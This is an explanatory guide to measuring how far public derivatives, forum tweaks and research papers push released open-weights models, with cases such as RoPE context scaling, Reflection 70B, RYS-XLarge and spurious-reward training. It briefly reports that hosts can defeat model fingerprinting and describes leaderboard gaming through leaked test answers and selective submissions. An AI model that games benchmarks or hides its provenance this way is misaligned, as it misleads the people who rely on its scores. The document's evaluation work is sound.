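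Developers can make the search easier by planting a mark before release. A fingerprint is a secret prompt and response that the developer trains into the model. The developer can later send the prompt to a suspect service and check the answer. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's writing that only the developer knows how to detect. Neither helps with models already released without one. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a host trying to avoid detection could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Marks can therefore find people who forgot to credit the original model, but they are weak evidence against anyone trying to hide its use.

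### Choosing 20 derivatives out of 400

Suppose the search finds 400 derivatives of Heron: 220 quantised copies, 120 fine-tunes and 60 merges. The tester can evaluate only 20. They repeat the developer's test on 100 public software bugs, where Heron scored 41%, and add 100 bugs that had not been published when the last derivative was uploaded. There are three obvious ways to pick the 20, and they give very different results.

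| How the tester picks the 20 | What they are | Top scorer on the public bugs | Same model on the fresh bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloads | 16 quantised copies, 4 chat fine-tunes | 46% | 41% |
| Highest claimed score | 17 coding fine-tunes, 3 merges | 88% | 39% |
| Random draw | 11 quantised copies, 6 fine-tunes, 3 merges | 47% | 42% |

The most downloaded derivatives of Heron are mostly smaller files that are easier to run. People choose them for their size rather than for better coding ability, so the download ranking is weak evidence that nobody has improved Heron.

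Going by the claimed scores, Heron's ability appears to have doubled. Only 50 of the 400 derivatives report a coding score, consistent with Horwitz and colleagues' finding that fewer than 15% of models on the site report any accuracy figure. Six of the 20 score above 75% on the public bugs but around 40% on the fresh ones, so they probably trained on the answers. The list also contains the university group's fine-tune from the first section, which scores 52% on the public bugs and 51% on the fresh ones. It ranked 90th by downloads, so the first method would have missed it.

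The random draw gives the best picture of a typical derivative, but it is a poor way to find a rare good one. The typical derivative performs about as well as Heron. If eight of the 400 can fix more than half the bugs, a random 20 has only a 34% chance of including any of them. Finding none in 20 would be quite possible even if 50 of the 400 were that good.

A better plan is to set aside the 220 quantised copies, which are unlikely to beat the original. This raises the chance that a random 20 includes at least one of the eight from 34% to 62%. The tester could then pick the ten models with the highest claimed scores on coding tests, the four most downloaded fine-tunes and merges, and six at random from the rest. The random picks could catch models with no claimed score and few downloads, such as an uploader's unadvertised side project.

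It also makes sense to spread the 20 across different branches of the tree, because close relatives tend to score alike. Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had a score on a particular version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They predicted a model's score by averaging its five nearest scored relatives in the tree, and were off by about 3 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. This method can estimate ordinary scores without running more tests, but it can't find an exceptional model, because an average is never higher than the best score in it.

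### Rerunning the tests and recording the result

Testers have to run the original model on their own machines, with the same test they use for its derivatives. Otherwise, a gap like the one between Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 could be mistaken for a change in ability.

The best of 20 scores will also be too high on average, by luck. If 20 derivatives were all as good as Heron, with a 41% chance of fixing each bug, their scores would typically differ from 41% by about 5 points, and the best would average about 50%. Real scores vary less, because some bugs are easy for a model and others are hopeless. The top few therefore need a second run on bugs that weren't used to choose them.

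If a derivative comes with a scaffold, the tester should run the original model with that scaffold too. The university group's 58% came from its fine-tune and its scaffold together. If plain Heron scores 46% with the scaffold and the fine-tune scores 52% without it, most of the gain probably came from the training. The scaffold's 5-point gain is within the noise on 100 bugs, so a larger test would be needed to show that the scaffold helps.

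The record should include the score, the derivative's name and exact version, the test, the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the date and the original model's score under the same conditions. It should also include the evidence that the model is a derivative, either the uploader's declaration or a weight comparison. Uploaders can delete or replace their files, so the tester should keep a copy if the licence allows it.

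### What a better score means

A derivative can beat the original because it learned something new from its training data, because that data included the test answers, or because the original already had the ability and the training made it easier to use. Of these, only leaked test answers disqualify a score from being the best demonstrated result. The difference between new learning and existing ability matters more when estimating how far the next team could get, and papers that fine-tune models under controlled conditions are better evidence of that difference than uploaded models are.

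The new learning may also have come from another model. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models and found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way whether they trained on another model's outputs. If someone fine-tuned Heron on 50,000 solutions written by a stronger closed model, the derivative's score is still valid as the best result shown for Heron. But the score also reflects the closed model's skill, and a team without access to such a model might not be able to reproduce it.

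A derivative's popularity is a poor guide to how well its maker documented it. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety and governance information in its card. They counted keywords, a crude measure, and did not look at capability scores, but there is no obvious reason to expect popular models to have more complete scores.

The number of derivatives measures how much attention a model gets. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, which shows that people like customising image generators. A model with 2,000 derivatives has had more people experimenting with it than one with 20, so its best public result is more likely to be close to the best it can do. But 1,500 of the 2,000 may be quantised copies, and the rest may be attempts at the same few popular tasks.

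A search that finds no improvement is therefore stronger evidence for some abilities than for others. If 60 people have published coding fine-tunes of Heron and none beats 52% on fresh bugs, then 52% is probably close to what a hobbyist with a small budget can get without a scaffold. If nobody has published a fine-tune for reading chemical diagrams, the search provides no evidence about how good Heron could become at it.

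## Reading forum posts and community leaderboards

Many discoveries about a released model never become an uploaded derivative. Someone finds a better prompt, a different setting or another way to run the same weights, and describes it on a forum. Other people enter a model on a community leaderboard, which runs the same tests on every entry. Forum posts usually explain the method but rarely include a comparable score, while leaderboard entries give comparable scores but often leave out the method.

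### What people post on r/LocalLLaMA

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run open-weights models on their own machines. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that he trusted pretty much only two evaluations of language models, and one of them was this forum's comment section.

For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected the forum's posts from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. After removing bots' messages, one-word comments and deleted content, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. Because that was too much to read, they used software to sort the posts into 56 topics and kept the 23 relevant to their questions. They then selected the posts with the most comments from those topics, leaving out posts that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. They read 134 posts closely,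 although the paper's statistics on the sample cover 124.

The sample favours popular threads, and the smallest had nine comments. A post that described a real discovery but got four replies was unlikely to be included. The study is therefore good evidence of how a finding develops once people notice it, but not of how many findings go unnoticed.

The 124 threads contain 14,813 comments by 5,647 people, an average of 2.6 each. At least half of those people commented only once and three quarters commented no more than twice, so the most active quarter wrote at least 60% of the comments. Ten people agreeing in a thread may be regulars who read the same posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test run by one person outside that group.

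Lee and colleagues found that people often post something useful but incomplete, and others extend it. For example, one member shared a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, and its training method but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Commenters asked for other sizes, and several members donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. In another thread, someone measured how much quality a model loses when quantised, and others added results until the group had compared versions stored at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits per weight. Some threads led to new software, such as AutoRAG, a toolkit for building and testing systems that look up documents before answering.

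Forum posts often lack evaluations. Members uploaded quantised models without any standard test of how they compared with the originals, and showed off document-search tools with no measure of accuracy. Commenters pointed out cherry-picked benchmarks and reported that highly praised models had failed when they tested them, and the original poster usually responded with new tests or an improved version. The first post in a thread is therefore often its least reliable part, and it is worth returning a few weeks later to see whether anyone got the same result.

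### How hobbyists made Llama read longer texts

Meta trained the first Llama models, released in February 2023, on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The models soon produced nonsense when given longer texts. In June 2023 hobbyists found that a very small change let the same models handle texts four times as long.

The change concerns how Llama keeps track of word order. Inside the model, each token has lists of numbers that the model compares with those of other tokens. Llama treats each list as a set of pairs, and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. For the token at position *m*, pair number *i* turns by

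*m* × 10,000^(−2*i*/*d*) radians,

where *d* is the length of the list, 128 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The first pair (*i* = 0) turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with each token, and the last pair turns thousands of times more slowly. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and so it can tell how far apart they are.

This scheme, called rotary position embedding (RoPE), can produce an angle for any position, but the model can only use angles like those it was trained on. The slowest pair turns by about 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens. At token 8,000 it would have turned by 53 degrees, which is outside the range covered in training.

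A hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev solved this by multiplying every position by 0.25 before computing the angles. Token 8,000 then gets the angles that token 2,000 had in training. The model has to handle fractional positions such as 1,000.25, but this proved much easier than handling positions beyond its training range. The change takes about two lines of code. Kaiokendev used it in SuperHOT, a fine-tune with a context length of about 8,000 tokens.

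On 27 June 2023, researchers at Meta published a paper with the same idea, which they called position interpolation. They noted that they had learned of kaiokendev's post just before releasing the paper. With brief fine-tuning, they had extended Llama's context to about 32,000 tokens. When they instead fine-tuned the model on longer texts without changing the positions, more than 10,000 batches of training increased the context it could use from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

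Within days, the Reddit user bloc97 improved the method in a post titled *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. Squeezing all positions equally slows the fastest pair, which the model needs to tell apart words that are close together. Bloc97 instead replaced the 10,000 in the formula with a larger number. For texts four times as long, that number is 10,000 × 4^(*d*/(*d*−2)), or about 40,900. The fastest pair then turns as before, the slowest turns at a quarter of its old speed, and the rest fall in between. According to the post, this worked beyond 8,000 tokens without fine-tuning. Another user, emozilla, suggested scaling only as much as each text requires, so that short texts are unaffected. The guide *LLM Context Length Extension* quotes his post, which credits kaiokendev with posting the idea first.

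The finding reached developers quickly. Hugging Face added position scaling to its widely used Transformers library in July 2023. At the end of August, bloc97 (Bowen Peng), emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle) and two co-authors published a paper on YaRN, a further improvement that extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later explained this family of methods on its blog. According to the post, kaiokendev's and Meta's version normally needs fine-tuning on one to ten billion tokens and leaves the model slightly worse on short texts.

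The early evidence was limited, however. Bloc97's post relied on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A model can predict most words in a long document from the last few paragraphs alone, so good perplexity doesn't show that it can use the beginning of the document. Later work added a more direct test, which hides a random number in a long text and asks the model for it. Someone at Meta who read the forum in June 2023 could have correctly concluded that Llama could take in 8,000 tokens, but would have needed this second test to know how much of the text it was using.

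### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on X and called it the world's top open-source model. He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to detect and correct its own mistakes, using training data from the company Glaive. He reported scores above those of leading closed models on several tests, including 99.2% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 79.7% on MATH (competition problems). The weights were on Hugging Face, so anyone could check these scores.

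Three findings discredited the claim. First, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and got a general-knowledge score below that of plain Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong with the upload and posted new files. Second, members of r/LocalLLaMA compared the weights with Meta's and reported that they looked like a light fine-tune of the older Llama 3. Third, Shumer gave some testers access to a private API, which did better, but users found signs that its answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model made by Anthropic.

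Shumer apologised on 10 September. In early October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published an account of what had happened. He denied that the API had used Claude, but acknowledged that a bug in the evaluation code had inflated two scores. The corrected figures were about 70% on MATH and 95% on GSM8K.

The only relevant test of the model was to run the downloaded files and the original Llama on the same questions, which took Artificial Analysis about two days. This didn't require settling the argument about the API, because outsiders can't see what runs behind a private API, so its results are no evidence about the published weights. Anyone who had recorded the announced scores as the best result shown for Llama 3.1 70B would have had to delete them within the week.

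### RYS, a high score without an explanation

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard let people submit any suitable open-weights model, including derivatives, and tested them all with the same software. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Hugging Face overhauled the leaderboard with harder tests meant to be more difficult to game. Some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, and a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 took first place.

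In mid-2024 David Noel Ng, who has a doctorate in chemistry and was working in his basement in Munich, beat that score without training anything. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Ng (2026) explains in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that he suspected the first layers read the input, the last ones prepare the output, and the ones between do the reasoning. If so, running some of the middle layers twice might help.

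Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which gives 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers to repeat. Running all the leaderboard's tests on each would have taken years on Ng's two gaming graphics cards, so he used two quick tests instead. One had 16 very hard arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number. The other asked the model to predict how strongly someone would feel certain emotions in various social situations. The best block was layers 45 to 51. Ng added a second copy of those seven layers to an existing fine-tune of Qwen2-72B and uploaded the result as RYS-XLarge (for "repeat your self"). He reports that it came first when the leaderboard tested it about a month later.

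| Test | RYS-XLarge score | Published change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest competition maths) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
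| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The published percentages must be changes relative to the original model's score, though they are easy to misread as differences in points. If they were differences in points, the six would average to the published 2.61, but they average 4.9. The last column converts them on that basis. The 17.72% increase on MuSR is a rise from about 20.1 to 23.7, and the average gain is 1.1 points.

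A gain that small could easily come from luck or leaked answers. But Ng chose the layers using two tests that were not on the leaderboard and changed no weights, so repeating them could not have taught the model any answers. This makes the result more convincing than most entries of the time.

For a long time almost nobody could learn from Ng's discovery. On the model's Hugging Face page, he disclosed that he had duplicated layers and said a paper was coming, but did not say which layers or how he had found them. Anyone who downloaded the model could have worked out which layers he had repeated, since the copies were identical, but how to find the right block in another model was much harder to guess. The paper never appeared, and he explained the method in a blog post on 9 March 2026, about 20 months after the discovery.

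Meanwhile, other people fine-tuned RYS-XLarge and its descendants without the explanation. One of the resulting models led the leaderboard in October 2024, according to Hugging Face's *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1*. Its maker had trained it on 1,500 examples. In early 2026, the four highest entries were all descendants of RYS-XLarge, with averages from 50.77 to 52.08. The later fine-tuning added at least six points to the 1.1 from repeated layers, so most of their lead came from fine-tuning.

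Independent tests in 2026 suggest that the effect is real but small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeated middle layers in seven families of models and found that plain repetition usually lowers scores. A block of layers takes an input *x* and adds a correction *F*(*x*). Running the block twice adds roughly two full corrections, and the later layers then receive something unlike anything they met in training. The team got better results by running the block several times but adding only a fraction of the correction each time:

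*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *F*(*x*ₖ)/*K*, for *K* runs in all.

Their full method, which mixes the result with the ordinary output, improved scores by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was 2.64 points, on MMLU-Pro. In the cleanest trial, where they fixed every setting in advance for a model they had not used before, gains on eight tests ranged from 0.19 to 1.14 points.

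After reading Ng's post, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested plain layer repetition on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. Repeating layers 18 to 22 helped, but repeating a block that straddled layer 6 ruined the model. This fits with the finding that plain repetition usually hurts. Ng searched thousands of blocks for one that didn't hurt, while Chen and colleagues tested a standard block in the middle. Ng's sequel, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, examines whether his result was specific to Qwen2-72B, which the leaderboard score could not show.

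### A curve through thousands of scores

Individual entries may mislead, but thousands of them together show how far people have pushed open-weights models in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses the Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate the score that strong derivatives reach for a given amount of compute used to pretrain the original model.

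They plotted each model's test score against the logarithm of that computation and fitted a curve that 98% of the models should fall below. They did not draw a line through the best scores, because the highest score rises with the number of people who try, and a single model trained on the test answers could raise it. They give the example of Benchmaxx, a derivative of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best derivatives of the same model scored 36% and 8%. They did not investigate why, but they note that several independent groups usually reproduce an improvement that works broadly.

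The curve has the form

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*)),

where *z* is the logarithm of the computation. It starts near a floor *y*₀, rises, and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. To place it near the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). For a model pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on both MATH Level 5 and MuSR, and 42% on GPQA.

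To test whether the curve held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, from before July 2024 to March 2025, then fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. The old curve still worked on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, where the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected were above it.

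In a separate analysis by model size, the score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of that rise comes from better original models, because developers now train small models with far more data and computation, so the rise doesn't show that someone could improve a 2023 model to 94%. In the first analysis, which compares models with similar pretraining computation, the maths curve rose mainly for the largest models.

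For someone tracking one model, the curve gives a rough idea of how much the model could still improve. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, took 10²⁴ operations to pretrain and scores 35% on MATH Level 5. Derivatives of comparable models score 54%, so a public improvement of almost 20 points would be unsurprising. On MMLU-Pro, the original models already lie close to the curve, so a claimed 20-point gain there deserves much more suspicion.

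The method covers only public derivatives. It also excludes the top 2% by design, so it can miss a new technique until others copy it. Llama 3 8B had 197 derivatives in the last period, of which the top 2% would be about four models. RYS-XLarge belonged to the kind of group that the curve excludes.

### How leaderboards mislead

Ng lost interest in the Open LLM Leaderboard partly because it became clear that some people were training on the test questions. Leaked answers are hard to prove from scores alone, but comparing scores on two similar tests can help. Zhang and colleagues predicted models' scores on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from their scores on an older maths test. If models released after the competition had seen its answers, they should do better than predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference among 90 models could easily have been due to chance. This method can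 detect widespread cheating but would miss a few contaminated models, which is why the previous section recommended fresh questions for individual derivatives.

People can also mislead without cheating by submitting many versions and showing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documented this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the site's rules let some companies publish only the result they liked. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but picking the best of 27 variants still inflates a rating by luck, just as picking the best of 20 derivatives does. If each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the best one is about 20 points too high. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI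 had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weights models together had received less than a third, which gave the two companies much more to learn from.

The model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one people can download. The Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the weights Meta published, they ranked 32nd. An open-weights entry is therefore evidence about the downloadable model only if it names the exact files tested.

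Scores can rise for trivial reasons too. Automatic tests mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it in an unexpected form. Westerhoff and colleagues found an example when they re-examined a system by Li and colleagues, which uses a small extra network to decide which layers to skip or repeat for each question. They reproduced its gain under the original conditions, but the gain came entirely from fixing the format of the answers. Using one fixed pattern of layers for every question did even better. With a prompt that already produced the right format, the network's first choice for all six models was to run the layers in their normal order. Such a gain may be useful to someone who needs well-formatted answers, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

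Finally, some leaderboards close. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard on 13 March 2025, nearly a year before Ng published his explanation. The old ranking still has 2024 models at the top because it leaves out the stronger ones released since.

### After the Open LLM Leaderboard

As of late 2026, a hobbyist can no longer submit a derivative to the Open LLM Leaderboard and get a comparable score for free, and its replacements cover only part of what it did. The research group Epoch AI compares many of the strongest models, including closed ones, but not the thousands of hobbyist derivatives. For derivatives, the closest successor in method is Proteus-2K, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues made by running the old leaderboard's tests on about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that weren't on it. On most tests, the curve from the old leaderboard still lay above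 the best of these models, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception.

Proteus-2K is a snapshot, and the team chose most of its models by the number of "likes" on Hugging Face. RYS-XLarge got onto the old leaderboard because Ng submitted it. A similar model today, from an unknown uploader, would probably not have enough likes to be tested, so whoever is tracking it has to do more of the comparison themselves. The old tests are still usable, and not every model needs to be tested. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same curve with about 20% of the testing, and as little as 5% on some tests, by choosing models that cover the whole range of pretraining computation.

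### Which claims to check first

People on a busy forum post far more claims than anyone can test. The best order for testing them depends on how much each claim would change the best demonstrated result, how likely it is to hold up, and how many resources the test would take.

The size of a claimed gain matters partly because large gains take far fewer questions to confirm. If two versions of a model give different results on one question in ten, the measured difference between their scores on 1,000 questions is typically off by about one point. A gain of 1.1 points, like RYS-XLarge's, would be hard to distinguish from chance on a test of that length. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. A gain of ten points should show up clearly on a few hundred.

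The table applies this to claims about Heron. The costs assume a rented server at $10 an hour and a test of 200 previously unpublished software bugs.

| What the person offers | What to do first | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, setting or scaffold for the original weights | run Heron with and without it on the same bugs | $20 |
| An uploaded derivative | run it and Heron on the same bugs, and compare their weights to confirm that they are related | $30 |
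| A training recipe but no weights | ask for the weights, and train a copy only if the claimed gain is large and nobody else does | $500 or more |
| Access to a private API | ask for the weights, since the API's answers may come from another model | nothing |
| A score and no details | ask for the code, and look again in a month | nothing |

The checks in the first row come first because they take little effort and a real finding there matters most. If changing a setting works, everyone with a copy of Heron can use the change the same day, without training or downloading anything. The context-length discovery was an example.

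It makes sense to log every serious claim on the day it appears, with its date, a link, the claimed score and the word "unconfirmed". Once someone else reproduces the score, it can become the best shown result. The log should keep the dates of both the claim and the confirmation, because the delay between them helps estimate how much is still unconfirmed or unseen.

A claim that fails should stay in the log with the reason. A case can be closed because the published weights score below the original, as with Reflection 70B, but not because nobody can explain the result. RYS-XLarge could have been logged in 2024 as a confirmed result for Qwen2-72B as soon as someone else had rerun it, with the method marked as unknown and a note to compare the two models' layers.

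## What papers have found in released weights

Research papers are the best public evidence of how far a developer's own figures can understate a model's ability, because researchers usually test a model before and after a change under the same conditions, and most forum posters don't. In 2025, four papers reported gains of more than 20 points on a mathematics test, all on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Later work reproduced some of these gains, found others to be smaller, and traced part of them to flaws in the tests.

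Three tests come up throughout. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 harder problems a year, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level.

### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to give an ordinary open-weights model the long step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI had introduced with its closed model o1. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and did the following:

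1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer to each.
2. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, which left 24,496.
3. They put together a set of 1,000, mostly from these, covering 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long reasoning.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 solutions.
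5. During testing, whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its answer.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The AIME percentages correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers out of 30. The fine-tuning gain is large enough to take seriously, but the two extra correct answers from "Wait" could be luck. MATH-500 is a steadier measure, where wrong answers fell from 80 to 35.

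Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, that cost roughly $20, excluding the 59,000 Gemini solutions, the failed experiments and the researchers' time. Most of the work went into choosing the questions. A model trained on 1,000 picked at random from the properly formatted ones scored only 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 took 394 processor-hours and gave about the same scores as training on the chosen 1,000.

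The team's own grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted the model to learn a way of reasoning. The training still worked, which suggests the model gained few new facts from it.

### One problem, two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a single repeated problem instead of the usual thousands. In the kind they used, the model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a 1 if it matches the known solution and a 0 if it doesn't. Training then raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the others.

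One problem that worked well for training was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already got the correct value, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts. The dataset's official solution was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, but training on it worked about as well as training on 12.7.

Training on the best single problem raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. Its average over six maths tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Of the 14 problems tried individually, 12 added at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong solution and one that was too hard for the model. The method reduces the data needed but not the computing. Each training step used 1,024 attempts and the best scores came after nearly 2,000 steps, so the model made about two million attempts at one problem.

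Much of the gain had little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, meaning that its developer had pretrained it on text but not yet tuned it to answer questions. Before Wang and colleagues trained it, one of its answers was just the word "Highlight" repeated, with no solution. They also tried training it with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4% on MATH-500, so training that contained no information about right answers was enough to produce 27 of the 38 points. On the six-test average, the same training produced only 7 of the 18 points, so the reward mattered more on harder material.

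Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 after training on one problem, and to 43.2% after training on 1,209. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improves a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects works better than natural ones.

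### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After 300 steps, its score on MATH-500 had risen 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1.

The team traced much of this to a habit the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. About 61% of those answers were right, compared with about a third of the plain-language answers. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Random rewards should raise probabilities as often as they lower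 them, but the limit keeps these changes from fully cancelling out, and the remainder favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the team removed the limit, training no longer reliably improved the model.

If this is right, people could have got much of the gain without training. Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, a prompt unrelated to mathematics beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points. The Python opening cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 8.2%. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. In their February 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

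### Whether Qwen had seen the questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. These results are hard to explain unless many of the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

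Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on these with correct rewards, but random rewards gave no reliable gain and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model recall test answers.

The first finding is better supported than the conclusion, because long arithmetic with awkward fractions is a different skill from solving competition problems. Random rewards could fail on that arithmetic and still bring out a real ability on MATH-500. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), finds three plausible explanations: the limit on updates, leaked questions, and the strength of the original model. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random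 rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure how much performance further training can get from a model without telling it which answers are right.

AIME 2025 gives a partial check because its questions are newer than the models. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding things other than correct solutions changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The leak may also affect *s1*. Muennighoff and colleagues removed from their training set any question that overlapped with their tests, but they couldn't change what Alibaba had used to pretrain the base model. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, exactly completed 4 of 30 AIME 2024 problems when given 60% of each.

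Wu and colleagues also found that Alibaba's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, sharply lowers the base models' starting scores. Without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well before reinforcement learning as it did afterwards with the template. The same training only marginally improved the Instruct version of this model, which Alibaba had tuned and published itself. Anyone measuring how much outsiders have added should therefore compare the outsiders' result with the best version the developer released, under the best prompt they can find.

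### Better answers from unchanged weights

Karan and Du (2025) did no training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling at low temperature, a common setting, favours the likelier tokens at each step. Karan and Du aimed to favour whole answers to which the model assigns a high probability, which gives different results.

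Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. One opening leads to a single solution, which the model would write 40% of the time. The other leads to three different solutions at 20% each. Sampling software can favour likely choices by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. If it squares the probabilities of the openings, it compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks the first opening 31% of the time. If it squares the probabilities of whole solutions, it compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2² and picks the first opening 57% of the time. Karan and Du use the fourth power instead of the square.

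Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates. The model writes 192 tokens. The software picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It compares the two versions using the model's own probabilities and tends to keep the more likely one. After ten rounds, the model goes on to the next 192 tokens.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (short programs) | GPQA Diamond |
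|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

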